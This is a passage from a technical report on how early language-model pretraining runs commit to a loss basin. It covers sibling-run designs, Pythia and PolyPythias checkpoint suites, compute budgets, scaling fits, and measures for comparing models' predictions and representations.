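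The third control is runs with independent initialization, which show how much models differ when they share no training. Such runs already exist for the smaller Pythia models. In a useful variation, Yunis compared branches from different trunks that had the same branch point and the same data order afterwards. These branches had neither linear mode connectivity nor similar leading directions in their weight matrices, so training on the same data in the same order doesn't make two models similar in these ways if their trunks differ.

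The last control is a spawn-and-perturb run, in which one small perturbation is the only difference between twins. Kwok and colleagues argue that the resulting divergence is a lower bound on the divergence under ordinary training noise, since independent noise can only add to it. If one perturbation leaves as large a barrier as reshuffling all the remaining text, the state at the branch point was already unstable. If only reshuffling leaves a barrier, runs separate only if they keep training on different batches. Speck and Shepard ran a control of this kind by replacing one row of text at step 200, but they had no reshuffled siblings to compare it with.

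### How many runs are enough?

The 45 pairs formed by ten siblings from one trunk are not independent observations, because each sibling appears in nine pairs and all ten inherit the same trunk. If that trunk committed unusually early, that would affect every pair.

The effect on the error bars is easy to calculate in a simple model. Write the difference between siblings $i$ and $j$ as $D_{ij}=\mu+t+s_i+s_j+e_{ij}$, where $\mu$ is the average over all possible trunks, $t$ is the peculiarity of this trunk, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are those of the two siblings, and $e_{ij}$ is the rest. With $n$ siblings from each of $K$ trunks, the average over all pairs within trunks has variance

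$$\frac{1}{K}\left(\sigma_t^2+\frac{4\sigma_s^2}{n}+\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n(n-1)}\right).$$

Extra siblings reduce the second and third terms, but only extra trunks reduce the first. Suppose, with invented values, that the standard deviations $\sigma_t$, $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_e$ are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 nats. Ten siblings from one trunk then give a standard error of 0.033 nats, while five trunks with two siblings each give 0.019 from the same number of finished runs. Treating the 45 pairs from one trunk as independent would give about 0.004, which is eight times too small.

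Published forking experiments use few trunks. Yunis used three trunks with three branches each. *One Model, Two Paths* uses three data orders for each of two parent models and states that these are not six independent pretraining runs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained one trunk per model size and give a similar warning about their results.

Once a coarse grid has found one branch point above the threshold and a later one below it, bisection can narrow down the commitment point. Suppose Pythia siblings that branch at step 1,000 end in different basins, and those that branch at step 16,000 end in the same one. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is step 4,000. If siblings that branch there still end in different basins, the next test is at step 8,000. If those end in the same basin, the next is at step 6,000, and a final test at 5,000 or 7,000 narrows the range to 1,000 steps, the spacing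 of the checkpoints. This takes four tests, whereas trying every checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 16,000 would take fourteen.

Bisection relies on the difference between siblings falling steadily as the branch point moves later. The researcher should check at least two branch points beyond the supposed commitment point, because the definition requires siblings to end alike from every later point. Trunks may also commit at different times, and bisecting each one separately shows this spread, which averaging them would hide.

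### Which checkpoint suites can be used?

The test needs several trunks, so PolyPythias, an extension of Pythia by van der Wal and colleagues, suits it well. They trained nine more runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and saved 154 checkpoints per run, as in Pythia. They also review earlier multi-seed releases, including the MultiBERTs (repeated runs of the 2018 language model BERT) and ten GPT-2 runs by Karamcheti and colleagues.

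| Suite | Models | Runs and checkpoints | Use for sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Ten sizes, 14M to 12B | One main run per size, 154 checkpoints | Widest range of sizes, all with the same data order, but only one trunk for each |
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | Ten runs per size including the original, 154 checkpoints each | Ten trunks per size, each with its own data order |
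| MultiBERTs | BERT-base only | 25 runs, with 28 intermediate checkpoints for five of them | BERT fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, so results may not carry over |
| GPT-2 runs | 124M and 355M | Ten runs, 600 checkpoints each | Most checkpoints per run, but only two sizes |
| DataDecide | Several sizes, including 300M and 750M | Repeated seeds; the text collections include C4 and Dolma | Checkpoints come from the middle of a falling schedule, so they need annealing before any comparison |
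| OLMo | Includes models with billions of parameters | Intermediate pretraining checkpoints | Kwok and colleagues used them to start fine-tuning runs |

At least some of the optimizer states for Pythia and PolyPythias are public. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* contains Adam's averages at all 154 checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter run, and EleutherAI's *Pythia-31M-seed7 GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* contains them for one of the PolyPythias. For any other suite, a researcher should look for the optimizer files of the exact checkpoints before planning the runs, and refill the averages as described above if the files are not available. The researcher should also check the licences of both the weights and the training text, because their terms can differ.

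Pythia also allows comparisons between model sizes. EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* page states that all the models trained on the same data in the same order, so siblings of the smallest and largest models could branch at the same token and receive the same reshuffled text. However, the peak learning rate falls from 0.001 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.00012 for the largest. If the larger model commits earlier, its lower learning rate may be the reason. The standard version of the suite is more suitable than the deduplicated one because its runs make just under one pass through the Pile, while the deduplicated runs make about one and a half passes through their smaller dataset.

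*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the data order for PolyPythias seed 2 was missing from the release, so that seed can't be replayed exactly until someone supplies it. The paper also excluded the 410-million-parameter run with seed 3 as failed. Van der Wal and colleagues had already flagged that run and the one with seed 4 because the loss spiked during both. The largest Pythia model once lacked several checkpoints, including step 51,000, but they have since been uploaded, according to a reply in the discussion *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*.

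Van der Wal and colleagues mention multi-seed runs of larger models, a set of ten 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models each trained from a different seed on 210 billion tokens. The checkpoints are not public, so researchers outside the project can't branch from them.

### Experiments that have branched language models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a protocol close to the one above for a different purpose. They measured how much combining several models improves accuracy, and how much of this gain is lost if the models share part of their training. They trained small transformers, with 0.8 to 170 million parameters, to predict text one byte at a time. Each run used 200 bytes of text per parameter. After a very short warm-up, the learning rate stayed constant until 160 bytes per parameter, then decayed. At four points they copied the model and its optimizer state, and trained the copy on the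 remaining text in a different order.

They measured how much the predictions of two finished models differ with a quantity called geometric spread. For two models that assign probabilities $q_1(y)$ and $q_2(y)$ to the next byte $y$, it is

$$\rho=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sum_y\sqrt{q_1(y)\,q_2(y)},$$

averaged over many contexts. Identical predictions give zero. If only two bytes are possible and one model gives them 90% and 10% while the other gives 80% and 20%, the spread is 0.010 nats. It also equals the loss that researchers save by averaging the two models' log-probabilities instead of using one of the models alone, on average.

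The table shows the spread between each original run and its branch, as a share of the spread between two runs with different initializations and data orders.

| Parameters | Branch at 0.5% of training | 2.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million | 104% | 97% | 72% | 28% |
| 21 million | 94% | 87% | 69% | 31% |
| 170 million | 91% | 83% | 69% | 38% |

Judged by their predictions, these models did not commit early. Siblings that shared the first 2.5% of training ended up almost as different as unrelated runs, and those that shared more than half of it still kept about a third of that difference. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a curve in which siblings that branch after a fraction $b/T$ of training lose a share $0.846\,(b/T)^{0.467}$ of the difference. By this formula, siblings keep three quarters of the difference if they branch at 7% of the run and half if they branch at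 32%. The commitment point therefore depends heavily on the threshold, as in the gradual outcome described in the previous section.

Having less training left explains little of the decline in retained difference between the second and third branch points. Siblings from the 12.5% mark had only a tenth less training left than those from the 2.5% mark, yet in the largest model the retained difference fell from 83% to 69%. The last column is harder to interpret, because those siblings had only 75 bytes per parameter left, and the learning rate was falling for more than half of that training. The percentages may also not carry over to longer runs. In checks at shorter training lengths, the branch point and the total length each had a separate effect, and their ratio alone predicted the result less well.

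The correlation between the final weights of an original run and its branch was between 0.37 and 0.58 for the earliest branch point and between 0.94 and 0.97 for the latest. Two models can thus have nearly the same weights and still disagree in their predictions a third as much as unrelated models do. Part of the correlation for the earliest branch point comes from the tables that convert bytes to and from the model's internal representation. Without these tables and the normalization weights, it drops to between 0.15 and 0.22.

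Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not measure loss barriers, so none of this shows whether the siblings shared a basin. Yunis did measure them, and one of the networks in the thesis is a language model, a 12-layer transformer with settings based on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. It was trained on WikiText-103, which contains about 100 million words of Wikipedia articles. The other networks were an image classifier, an image generator and a speech recognizer. Yunis saved ten branch points within the first five epochs, trained the branches to the end, and measured the barrier with the same formula as this report.

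Siblings of all four networks were linearly connected by the end of the fourth epoch at the latest. For the language model, this is early if counted in steps, because one pass through WikiText-103 takes about 200 steps with batches of 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so four epochs are fewer than 1,000 steps. But by then the model had been trained on the full text four times. All later noise came from the order of text it had already seen, whereas a large model gets new text until the end of its run. This shows that a small language model can commit to a basin early under these conditions, but it is weak evidence about a run that uses most of its text once.

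The language model also showed the link described earlier between low barriers and shared top singular vectors. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, $W=\sum_j \sigma_j u_j v_j^\top$, where the singular value $\sigma_j$ is the strength of a part and the singular vectors $u_j$ and $v_j$ are its output and input directions. For the same matrix in two siblings, the agreement on part $j$ is

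$$a_j=|u_j\cdot u'_j|\,|v_j\cdot v'_j|,$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. As the barrier fell, agreement rose only on the strongest parts, and the weaker parts hardly agreed at all. This would explain how siblings can be far apart in weight space and still have no barrier between them, since they share only the few directions that matter most.

In the thesis's perturbation test, Yunis broke both the connection and the agreement by adding strong noise at epoch 4, from 10% to 250% of the size of the weights. Noise this large changes much more than the leading directions, so the test doesn't prove that losing those directions causes the barrier. It also doesn't show how much noise a committed language model can absorb.

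The link could still save effort by suggesting where to start the bisection. The strongest directions settle earlier in a run than the weaker ones, and they can be tracked in published Pythia checkpoints without training a model. The step at which the strongest directions stop turning would be a sensible starting point, although only sibling runs can show whether the model has committed by then.

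## What would the experiment cost, and can small models stand in for frontier ones?

With a public trunk, almost all of the cost is in training the siblings. Training a transformer takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and computing the gradients takes about twice as many operations. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights on each token, so *Limite 1B* (2026) counts only the active ones in its estimates. The biggest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion weights but activates 49 billion per token.

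A sibling that branches after a fraction $f$ of the run has only $1-f$ of it left to train. With $n_i$ new siblings at each branch point $f_i$, the total is

$$C=6ND\sum_i n_i(1-f_i),\qquad \text{GPU-hours}=\frac{C}{3600\,P\,u},$$

where $P$ is the chip's peak speed in operations per second and $u$ is its utilization, the share of that peak reached in practice. The Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has a peak of about $9.89\times10^{14}$ in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization it performs $1.42\times10^{18}$ operations an hour. For rental prices, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 1.50 to 3.00 dollars per GPU-hour.

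### Worked budgets

One run of Pythia-410M on 300 billion tokens takes $6\times(4.1\times10^8)\times(3\times10^{11})\approx7.4\times10^{20}$ operations, or about 520 H100-hours. Suppose a researcher starts one new sibling run at each of steps 0, 512, 1,000, 3,000, 7,000, 14,000, 29,000 and 72,000, and compares each with the original run. Each sibling trains only for the remainder of the 143,000 steps, so the eight together equal 7.1 full runs, or about 3,700 H100-hours, which would cost 5,500 to 11,000 dollars.

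The 40% utilization figure may be optimistic for a small research group. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports using 1,136 GPU-hours on A100s, Nvidia's previous generation, to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, which implies roughly 30% utilization. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35%. At 15%, the eight siblings would need 9,800 H100-hours. Measuring the barriers adds very little compute. Evaluating eleven blends of two Pythia-410M models on 10 million tokens each takes less than four minutes on one H100.

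This budget covers only one trunk, and trunks may differ. Repeating the grid on five PolyPythias trunks would cost $28,000 to $55,000 at 40% utilization, which a university group could still afford.

Larger models quickly become expensive to train. The 7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model trained on about 22 trillion tokens. It has 9.0 billion weights, about two billion of them in the tables that convert tokens to and from its internal representation. Looking up a token in the input table takes almost no compute, so about 8.0 billion weights count towards the compute estimate. Most of the expense comes from the long training run. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 210 billion tokens, as in the ten Llama 2 runs that van der Wal and colleagues mention, would need less than 1% as much compute.

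The best public figures for a frontier model are for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists it as the largest known training run, at about $5\times10^{26}$ operations. It separately estimates that the training used 246 million H100-hours and cost 490 million dollars. The operation count and H100-hours together imply a utilization of 57%, which is high, and Epoch AI warns that the xAI statements behind its figures are often vague. The figures also cover all of Grok 4's training, while siblings would repeat only pretraining.

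| Model and training length | Operations per run | H100-hours per run | H100-hours for eight siblings | Cost of eight siblings, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, 300 billion tokens | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | 520 | 3,700 | 5,500 to 11,000 |
| 7B model, 210 billion tokens | 8.8 × 10²¹ | 6,200 | 44,000 | 66,000 to 130,000 |
| *K2-Horizon* 7B, 22 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 740,000 | 5.3 million | 8 to 16 million |
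| Grok 4, all training | 5 × 10²⁶ | 246 million | 1.75 billion | 3.5 billion |

The first three rows assume 40% utilization and the prices above, and the last uses Epoch AI's estimates. On its *Colossus 2* page, Epoch AI estimates that the Memphis data centre has computing power equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. Training eight siblings of Grok 4 would take the whole site about 66 days, and training a single early sibling would take nine. Today's largest training runs are probably bigger than Grok 4's, since Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

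Training a single frontier sibling would be expensive but possible. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on research and development compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of released models. Repeating all of those runs once would have increased the spending by about 10%.

More efficient pretraining could also make the experiment affordable on capable models. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model with about one fiftieth of the operations, for around $0.5 million. Eight siblings at that price would cost about $3.6 million. But an outside group would need Magic's recipe and checkpoints, and a model trained so differently might also commit at a different point.

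At every scale, the early siblings use the most compute. In the Pythia grid, the five that branch in the first 5% of training account for 4.9 of the 7.1 runs' worth of compute. Leaving out the two latest branch points saves only 1.3 runs. The experiment needs the early siblings to test whether models commit early.

### Cheaper designs

Stopping the siblings before the end of the run saves the most compute. On Pythia-410M, each sibling could train for about 14,000 steps after its branch point and then anneal for 2,000. Its partner would be the published checkpoint from the step where annealing starts, annealed in the same way. Each pair then takes about 18,000 training steps, so eight pairs take roughly as much compute as one full run instead of 7.1. Siblings that branch early and late would also have the same number of steps to diverge from their partners.

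The drawback of short runs is that the siblings may still be moving apart when training stops. In the image networks that Kwok and colleagues studied, barriers and weight distances kept growing during training, but neither followed the exponential growth that a simple linear theory predicts. We therefore have no reliable formula for projecting a short run's barrier to the end of training. A large barrier after 14,000 steps is good evidence that the siblings have separated, but a small one is much weaker evidence that they will stay together. Training one or two pairs to the end would give some idea of how misleading the short runs are.

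Bisection saves less money than one might expect. The search in the previous section's Pythia example needs six siblings. All of them branch early, so together they take 5.7 runs' worth of training, although they locate the commitment point much more precisely than the grid does. Four of the six must run one after another, and one noisy result can send the search into the wrong half of the range. Bisection also reveals little about the rest of the curve, and a second measure with a different commitment point would need its own search.

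Short siblings are easier to interpret when the trunk has a constant learning rate, because the researcher can anneal a copy from any step without planning the run's length in advance. Suppose the researcher trains one such trunk and starts eight siblings from it, each lasting a tenth of a run. At two points in each sibling's training, the researcher copies the sibling and the trunk and anneals both copies for 1% of a run. The total is $1+0.8+0.32\approx2.1$ runs, compared with 8.1 for the trunk and eight full-length siblings. Comparing the two barriers from each sibling shows whether the gap is still growing. This design can't use the Pythia checkpoints, whose learning rate falls throughout, and its result may not apply to models trained on a falling schedule.

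Some laboratories already have forked pretraining runs, such as the one ByteDance made to test annealing. Comparing the weights of such forks would cost almost nothing and could be done at a scale that outside researchers can't afford. But the forks usually start late, and they often differ in learning rate or data mix rather than in data order. A low barrier between them would therefore be weak evidence of early commitment, and a high barrier, though more informative, might be caused by the change of settings.

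Researchers can also save compute when estimating the noise floor for benchmark scores. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes ten training runs of a 1-billion-parameter model with different initializations and data orders. Across benchmarks, the variation between runs correlated closely with the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run ($R^2$ of 0.82 for initialization and 0.86 for data order). Researchers can therefore use one run to identify benchmarks that are too noisy to use. They can't use one run to estimate the noise floor for a loss barrier, because checkpoints taken close together in the same run have had no time to separate.

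Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for the barrier. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and substantial differences remained when only the initialization varied. Each of those runs takes about as much compute as one run of Pythia-410M. At this scale, a difference in score between two siblings could easily be due to chance.

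### Does stability change with model size?

No published experiment has measured the commitment point of language models over a wide range of sizes, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In the small models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues branched, siblings that branched early ended up more alike as model size grew, while those that branched late ended up less alike.

Very small models may be poor stand-ins for another reason. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* compared the predictions of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, trained from different random seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike across seeds, and this happened faster in larger models. The smallest models hardly converged, and their predictions ended about as far apart as they had started. An experiment limited to very small models could miss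 a tendency that appears only in larger ones.

The timing of commitment may also vary with model size. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* found that several changes in how training examples affect Pythia models come later in smaller models than in larger ones. But van der Wal and colleagues found that linguistic information inside the models follows similar paths at all five PolyPythias sizes, with improvement starting around step 1,000 and slowing around step 10,000. Some milestones therefore happen at roughly the same step across model sizes and others don't, and it isn't known whether the commitment point does.

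Averaging experiments hint that larger models are more stable. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained parallel copies of a model and combined their changes every 30 steps. With eight copies, the final loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a 35-million-parameter model, but only 1.1% higher for a 2.4-billion-parameter one. Averaging should raise the loss less when the copies stay in the same basin, so this trend is consistent with larger models being more stable. The evidence is weak because the copies have little time to separate in 30 steps, and the larger models also trained on more text.

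Larger models may not be more stable in every sense. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* tested 20 seeds per setting and found that larger models diverged more often when the training text contained random noise. None of the runs on clean text diverged. This need not conflict with the averaging result, because a run whose loss diverges has not simply ended up in another basin.

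Differences in training settings could also look like an effect of size. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, Kwok and colleagues found that a warm-up ten times as long and a batch four times as large each reduced sensitivity to small disturbances. Adam and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, increased it. The most stable network was wider and shallower but had a similar number of weights, so that result reflects shape rather than size. Combining this network with the longer warm-up made it more stable still, but a disturbance at initialization still left a barrier.

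Developers often train larger language models with larger batches and lower learning rates. If larger models commit earlier, these settings may be the cause. A study of size should therefore either hold the settings fixed or train models of one size with two combinations of batch size and learning rate.

### Fitting a line across sizes

To extrapolate to frontier models, a researcher needs the commitment point at four or more model sizes, found with the same measure and threshold each time and expressed in a unit of training progress chosen in advance. The natural first fit is a power law, $k^*=aN^b$, where $k^*$ is the commitment point and $N$ is the model size. This is a straight line on log-log axes.

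Take four invented results, with commitment after 10 billion tokens at 70 million parameters, 25 billion at 160 million, 20 billion at 410 million and 50 billion at 1 billion. The best-fitting line is

$$k^*\approx 44\ \text{billion tokens}\times\left(\frac{N}{10^9}\right)^{0.51}.$$

This predicts that a model with 100 billion parameters commits after 470 billion tokens. With only four points, however, the 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from −0.30 to 1.32, so the data don't show whether larger models commit earlier or later. The interval for the prediction runs from 3.6 billion to 61 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 20 trillion tokens could commit as early as the first 0.02% of training or not commit by the end.

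If a fifth result, at 12 billion parameters, fell on the same line, at about 160 billion tokens, the interval for the 100-billion-parameter model would shrink to between 120 billion and 1.8 trillion tokens. Training eight siblings of Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model would cost about 160,000 to 320,000 dollars, which is a better use of money than adding more small models. The interval would still assume that the same straight line continues beyond 12 billion parameters, which data from smaller models cannot guarantee.

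The answer can depend on whether training is measured in tokens or as a share of the run. The invented line puts commitment at 470 billion tokens, which is early in a 20-trillion-token run (2.3%). But every Pythia model trains on 300 billion tokens, so the same four points fit equally well if the commitment point is a share of the run. The line then puts commitment at 156% of the run, which means the large model never commits. Pythia alone can't be used to tell which measure is right, because its runs all have the same length.

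A better design would vary size and training length separately. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* used models with 0.5, 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all with the same batch size and a standard run of 21 billion tokens. Training one such trunk at each size, with eight siblings per trunk, would take about 8,300 H100-hours at 40% utilization and cost $12,000 to $25,000. Repeating everything with 42 billion tokens would bring the total to $37,000 to $74,000 and show whether the commitment point moves with the length of the run. The 7-billion-parameter model would still see only six tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for the *K2-Horizon* model of the same size. The experiment also could not detect a commitment point later than 42 billion tokens.

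## How should differences in behaviour between sibling runs be measured?

A loss barrier takes minutes to compute from two sets of weights, so it is useful for finding branch points to study more closely. But early commitment matters mostly because of how the finished model behaves, and a barrier is an unreliable measure of that. Two models can answer many questions differently with no barrier between them, or compute nearly the same function despite a high barrier because their weights are arranged differently.

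### Same basin, different answers

Loss is an average, so it doesn't show which examples a model gets wrong. Suppose two siblings each score 90% on a test of 1,000 questions. They could miss the same 100 questions, or they could miss entirely different ones, in which case there are 200 questions that only one of them gets right. Both cases give the same scores, and both are compatible with a zero barrier.

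Image networks in the same basin do differ in this way. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis reports that siblings at the corners of one low-loss region shared only a small number of correct predictions. The number shared by a whole group falls as the group grows, so this is weaker evidence about any single pair. Kwok and colleagues compared pairs and found that networks with no barrier between them still had different internal representations in the last block before the output.

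A blend of two networks can work well because it runs two different functions in parallel. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) looked for a reordering of one image network's units that makes each network's weights map the other's activity to nearly zero. If $W^{(1)}_{\ell+1}$ is the weight matrix that follows layer $\ell$ in the first network, and $a^{(2)}_\ell$ is the second network's activity at that layer, the condition is $W^{(1)}_{\ell+1}a^{(2)}_\ell\approx 0$, and the same with the networks exchanged. Adding the two sets of weights then gives a network in which every layer carries the sum of both networks' activity.

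Ito and colleagues tried this with two ResNet-20s of 16 times the standard width, one trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and the other on the remaining five. The merged network classified 83.3% of the combined test images correctly, compared with 79.5% for averaging the two networks' outputs. In the ideal case, the network at the midpoint of the line between the two ranks the classes in the same order as the sum of their outputs, but its own outputs are smaller. A merged network that works therefore doesn't prove that the two original networks do the same thing. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and merging generally worked better in wider ones, so it is unclear how often ordinary siblings of a language model would connect in this way.

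### High barriers between similar models

Transformers have more symmetries than the reordering of units. The layers of a transformer communicate through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, and rotating that list leaves the model's output unchanged if every layer's weights rotate with it. There is also freedom inside each attention head, which compares tokens by multiplying query weights $W_Q$ with key weights $W_K$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

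$$(XW_QM)(XW_KM^{-\top})^\top = XW_QW_K^\top X^\top,$$

so the head computes the same comparison with different weights. The way a model encodes the position of tokens can restrict the choice of $M$.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, used these symmetries to align separately trained language models. They began with weight matching, which picks the arrangement that brings the two sets of weights closest together. They then used gradient descent to train the rotations and the matrices inside the heads, to lower the loss of random blends of the two models. Each Pythia pair consisted of the standard model and one of the same size trained on the deduplicated Pile.

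| Pair | Barrier before alignment (nats) | Barrier after alignment (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 5.90 | 0.06 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

None of the alignments changes what either original model computes, so most of the original barrier in these pairs comes from how the weights are arranged. Weight matching alone would not have shown this, because it left the barrier at 6.04 nats for Pythia-160M and raised it to 5.65 nats for Pythia-410M. When weight matching failed to lower the barriers between their perturbed image networks, Kwok and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks computed different functions. That inference would be unreliable for transformers.

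It is harder to say how similar the aligned models are. Li and Shen describe the barriers for the medium-sized models as near zero, but 0.18 nats is nine times the 0.02-nat threshold suggested earlier for siblings. They also trained the alignment on WikiText and measured the barrier on WikiText's test set, which makes the barrier look smaller than it is, because the alignment can fit the blends to WikiText but can't improve the two original models. For Pythia-410M, the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) is 22.3 and 24.5 at the two ends of the line, 16.7 a tenth of the way along it, and 33.8 at the midpoint. The midpoint is 0.37 nats above the average of the ends but 0.70 nats above the blend at one tenth, so comparing it with the unadapted ends misses about half of the rise in the middle.

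The blends also lose abilities. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-410M scores 81.5%, the aligned blend 60.0% and the unaligned blend 31.5%. On the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions, the original scores 51.9% and the aligned blend 35.7%.

The Pythia pairs were not siblings, and their training text differed, so these results don't identify a commitment point. But they show that a high barrier between siblings doesn't prove that the order of later data changed the function. A study that uses learned alignment should fit the alignment on one body of text and measure the barrier on another. It should also align some pairs of models that are known to behave differently, to find out how far the method lowers the barrier between them. Neither a high nor a low barrier shows how alike two models are, so the study has to compare their behaviour directly.

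### Comparing probabilities

The most detailed comparison uses the probabilities that two siblings assign to the next token. If these are $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ in the same context, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

averaged over many contexts. Take two possible tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10% in one model and 80% and 20% in the other. The divergence is 0.037 nats in one direction and 0.044 in the other. KL has no upper limit, and a few tokens can dominate it. A token that has a probability of 1% in $p$ and one in a million in $q$ adds 0.092 nats on its own.

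The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares both models with their average, $m=\tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. It is 0.010 nats for the two-token example, and the one-in-a-million token would add only about 0.0035 nats. JS is therefore the better main measure to report. KL is useful for finding contexts in which one sibling has almost ruled out a continuation that the other might still produce.

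Averaging can hide rare differences in both measures. If two siblings give entirely different outputs in one context out of 100,000 and identical outputs everywhere else, their average JS divergence is at most 0.000007 nats. Agreement on common words can also hide differences on rarer ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* found that independently trained Pythia models came to agree fairly well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the". On infrequent tokens, the finished models differed more than they had before training. A sibling study should therefore report results for frequent and infrequent tokens separately.

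The same paper explains why correlation is a poor substitute for divergence. If two models base their predictions only on word frequency, and one is more confident than the other, their surprisals at each token are almost perfectly correlated even though their probabilities differ. Two untrained models have nearly uncorrelated surprisals, even though both give almost the same probability to every token.

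### Comparing answers

For questions with a fixed set of answers, the simplest measure is the share on which two models agree. Some of that agreement comes from chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two models answered independently, each with its usual mix of answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes a version in which agreement means being right or wrong together. For accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, the expected value is

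$$p_e=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

By this count, two independent models match on 82% of questions if both have 90% accuracy, and on 50% if both have 50% accuracy. If two siblings with 90% accuracy match on 94%, then $\kappa=(0.94-0.82)/0.18=0.67$.

Kappa becomes unstable when nearly all the answers are the same. If two models each refuse 99% of harmful requests and their lapses are independent, they agree on about 98% of requests and kappa is 0. If the lapses coincide, they agree on 100% and kappa is 1. A difference of two percentage points in agreement moves kappa from 0 to 1, so with a few hundred requests the result depends on a handful of answers. Researchers should publish the raw counts next to kappa.

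Overlap of errors is a stricter test, because it ignores the questions that both models get right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the questions that at least one of them misses:

$$O=\frac{\text{questions with the same wrong answer}}{\text{questions that at least one model misses}}.$$

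The expected overlap is well above what random guessing would give, because some wrong answers are common to all models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed 2,485 pairs of models on the HELM benchmarks and found that when both models were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among three wrong options. The rate was higher for more accurate models, so two siblings could share more errors than two earlier models simply because both had improved. The 2026 paper estimates the expected overlap for each question from the wrong answers of other models. In a sibling experiment, runs with independent seeds could supply this baseline. The measure is less informative when both models make few mistakes, because there are few errors to compare.

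Unlike these measures, diagnostic sets show which rule a model has learned, because they contain only examples on which two plausible rules give different answers. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a model that matches the verb to the main noun prefers "are", while one that matches it to the nearest noun prefers "is". Ordinary test sentences hardly distinguish these rules, because in most of them, as in "The keys are", both rules give the same verb. HANS is a diagnostic set for rules about whether one sentence implies another.

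For a pair of sentences $s_A$ and $s_B$, one following each rule, a model's preference for rule A is

$$r=\frac{p(s_A)}{p(s_A)+p(s_B)}.$$

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* used this form for pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The share of pairs with $r$ above one half is the accuracy for rule A, and the difference between two siblings' accuracies shows whether they learned different rules. A diagnostic set covers only the rules its designers thought of, so two siblings may agree on it and still differ in an untested rule.

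### Comparing representations and further training

A model's internal activity may reveal differences that its answers do not. Run the same inputs through both siblings and record one layer's activity in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each hidden unit. After subtracting each column's mean, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

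where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is 1 when the two representations match up to a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Kwok and colleagues convert it to an angle, with 0 for matching representations and $\pi/2$ for unrelated ones.

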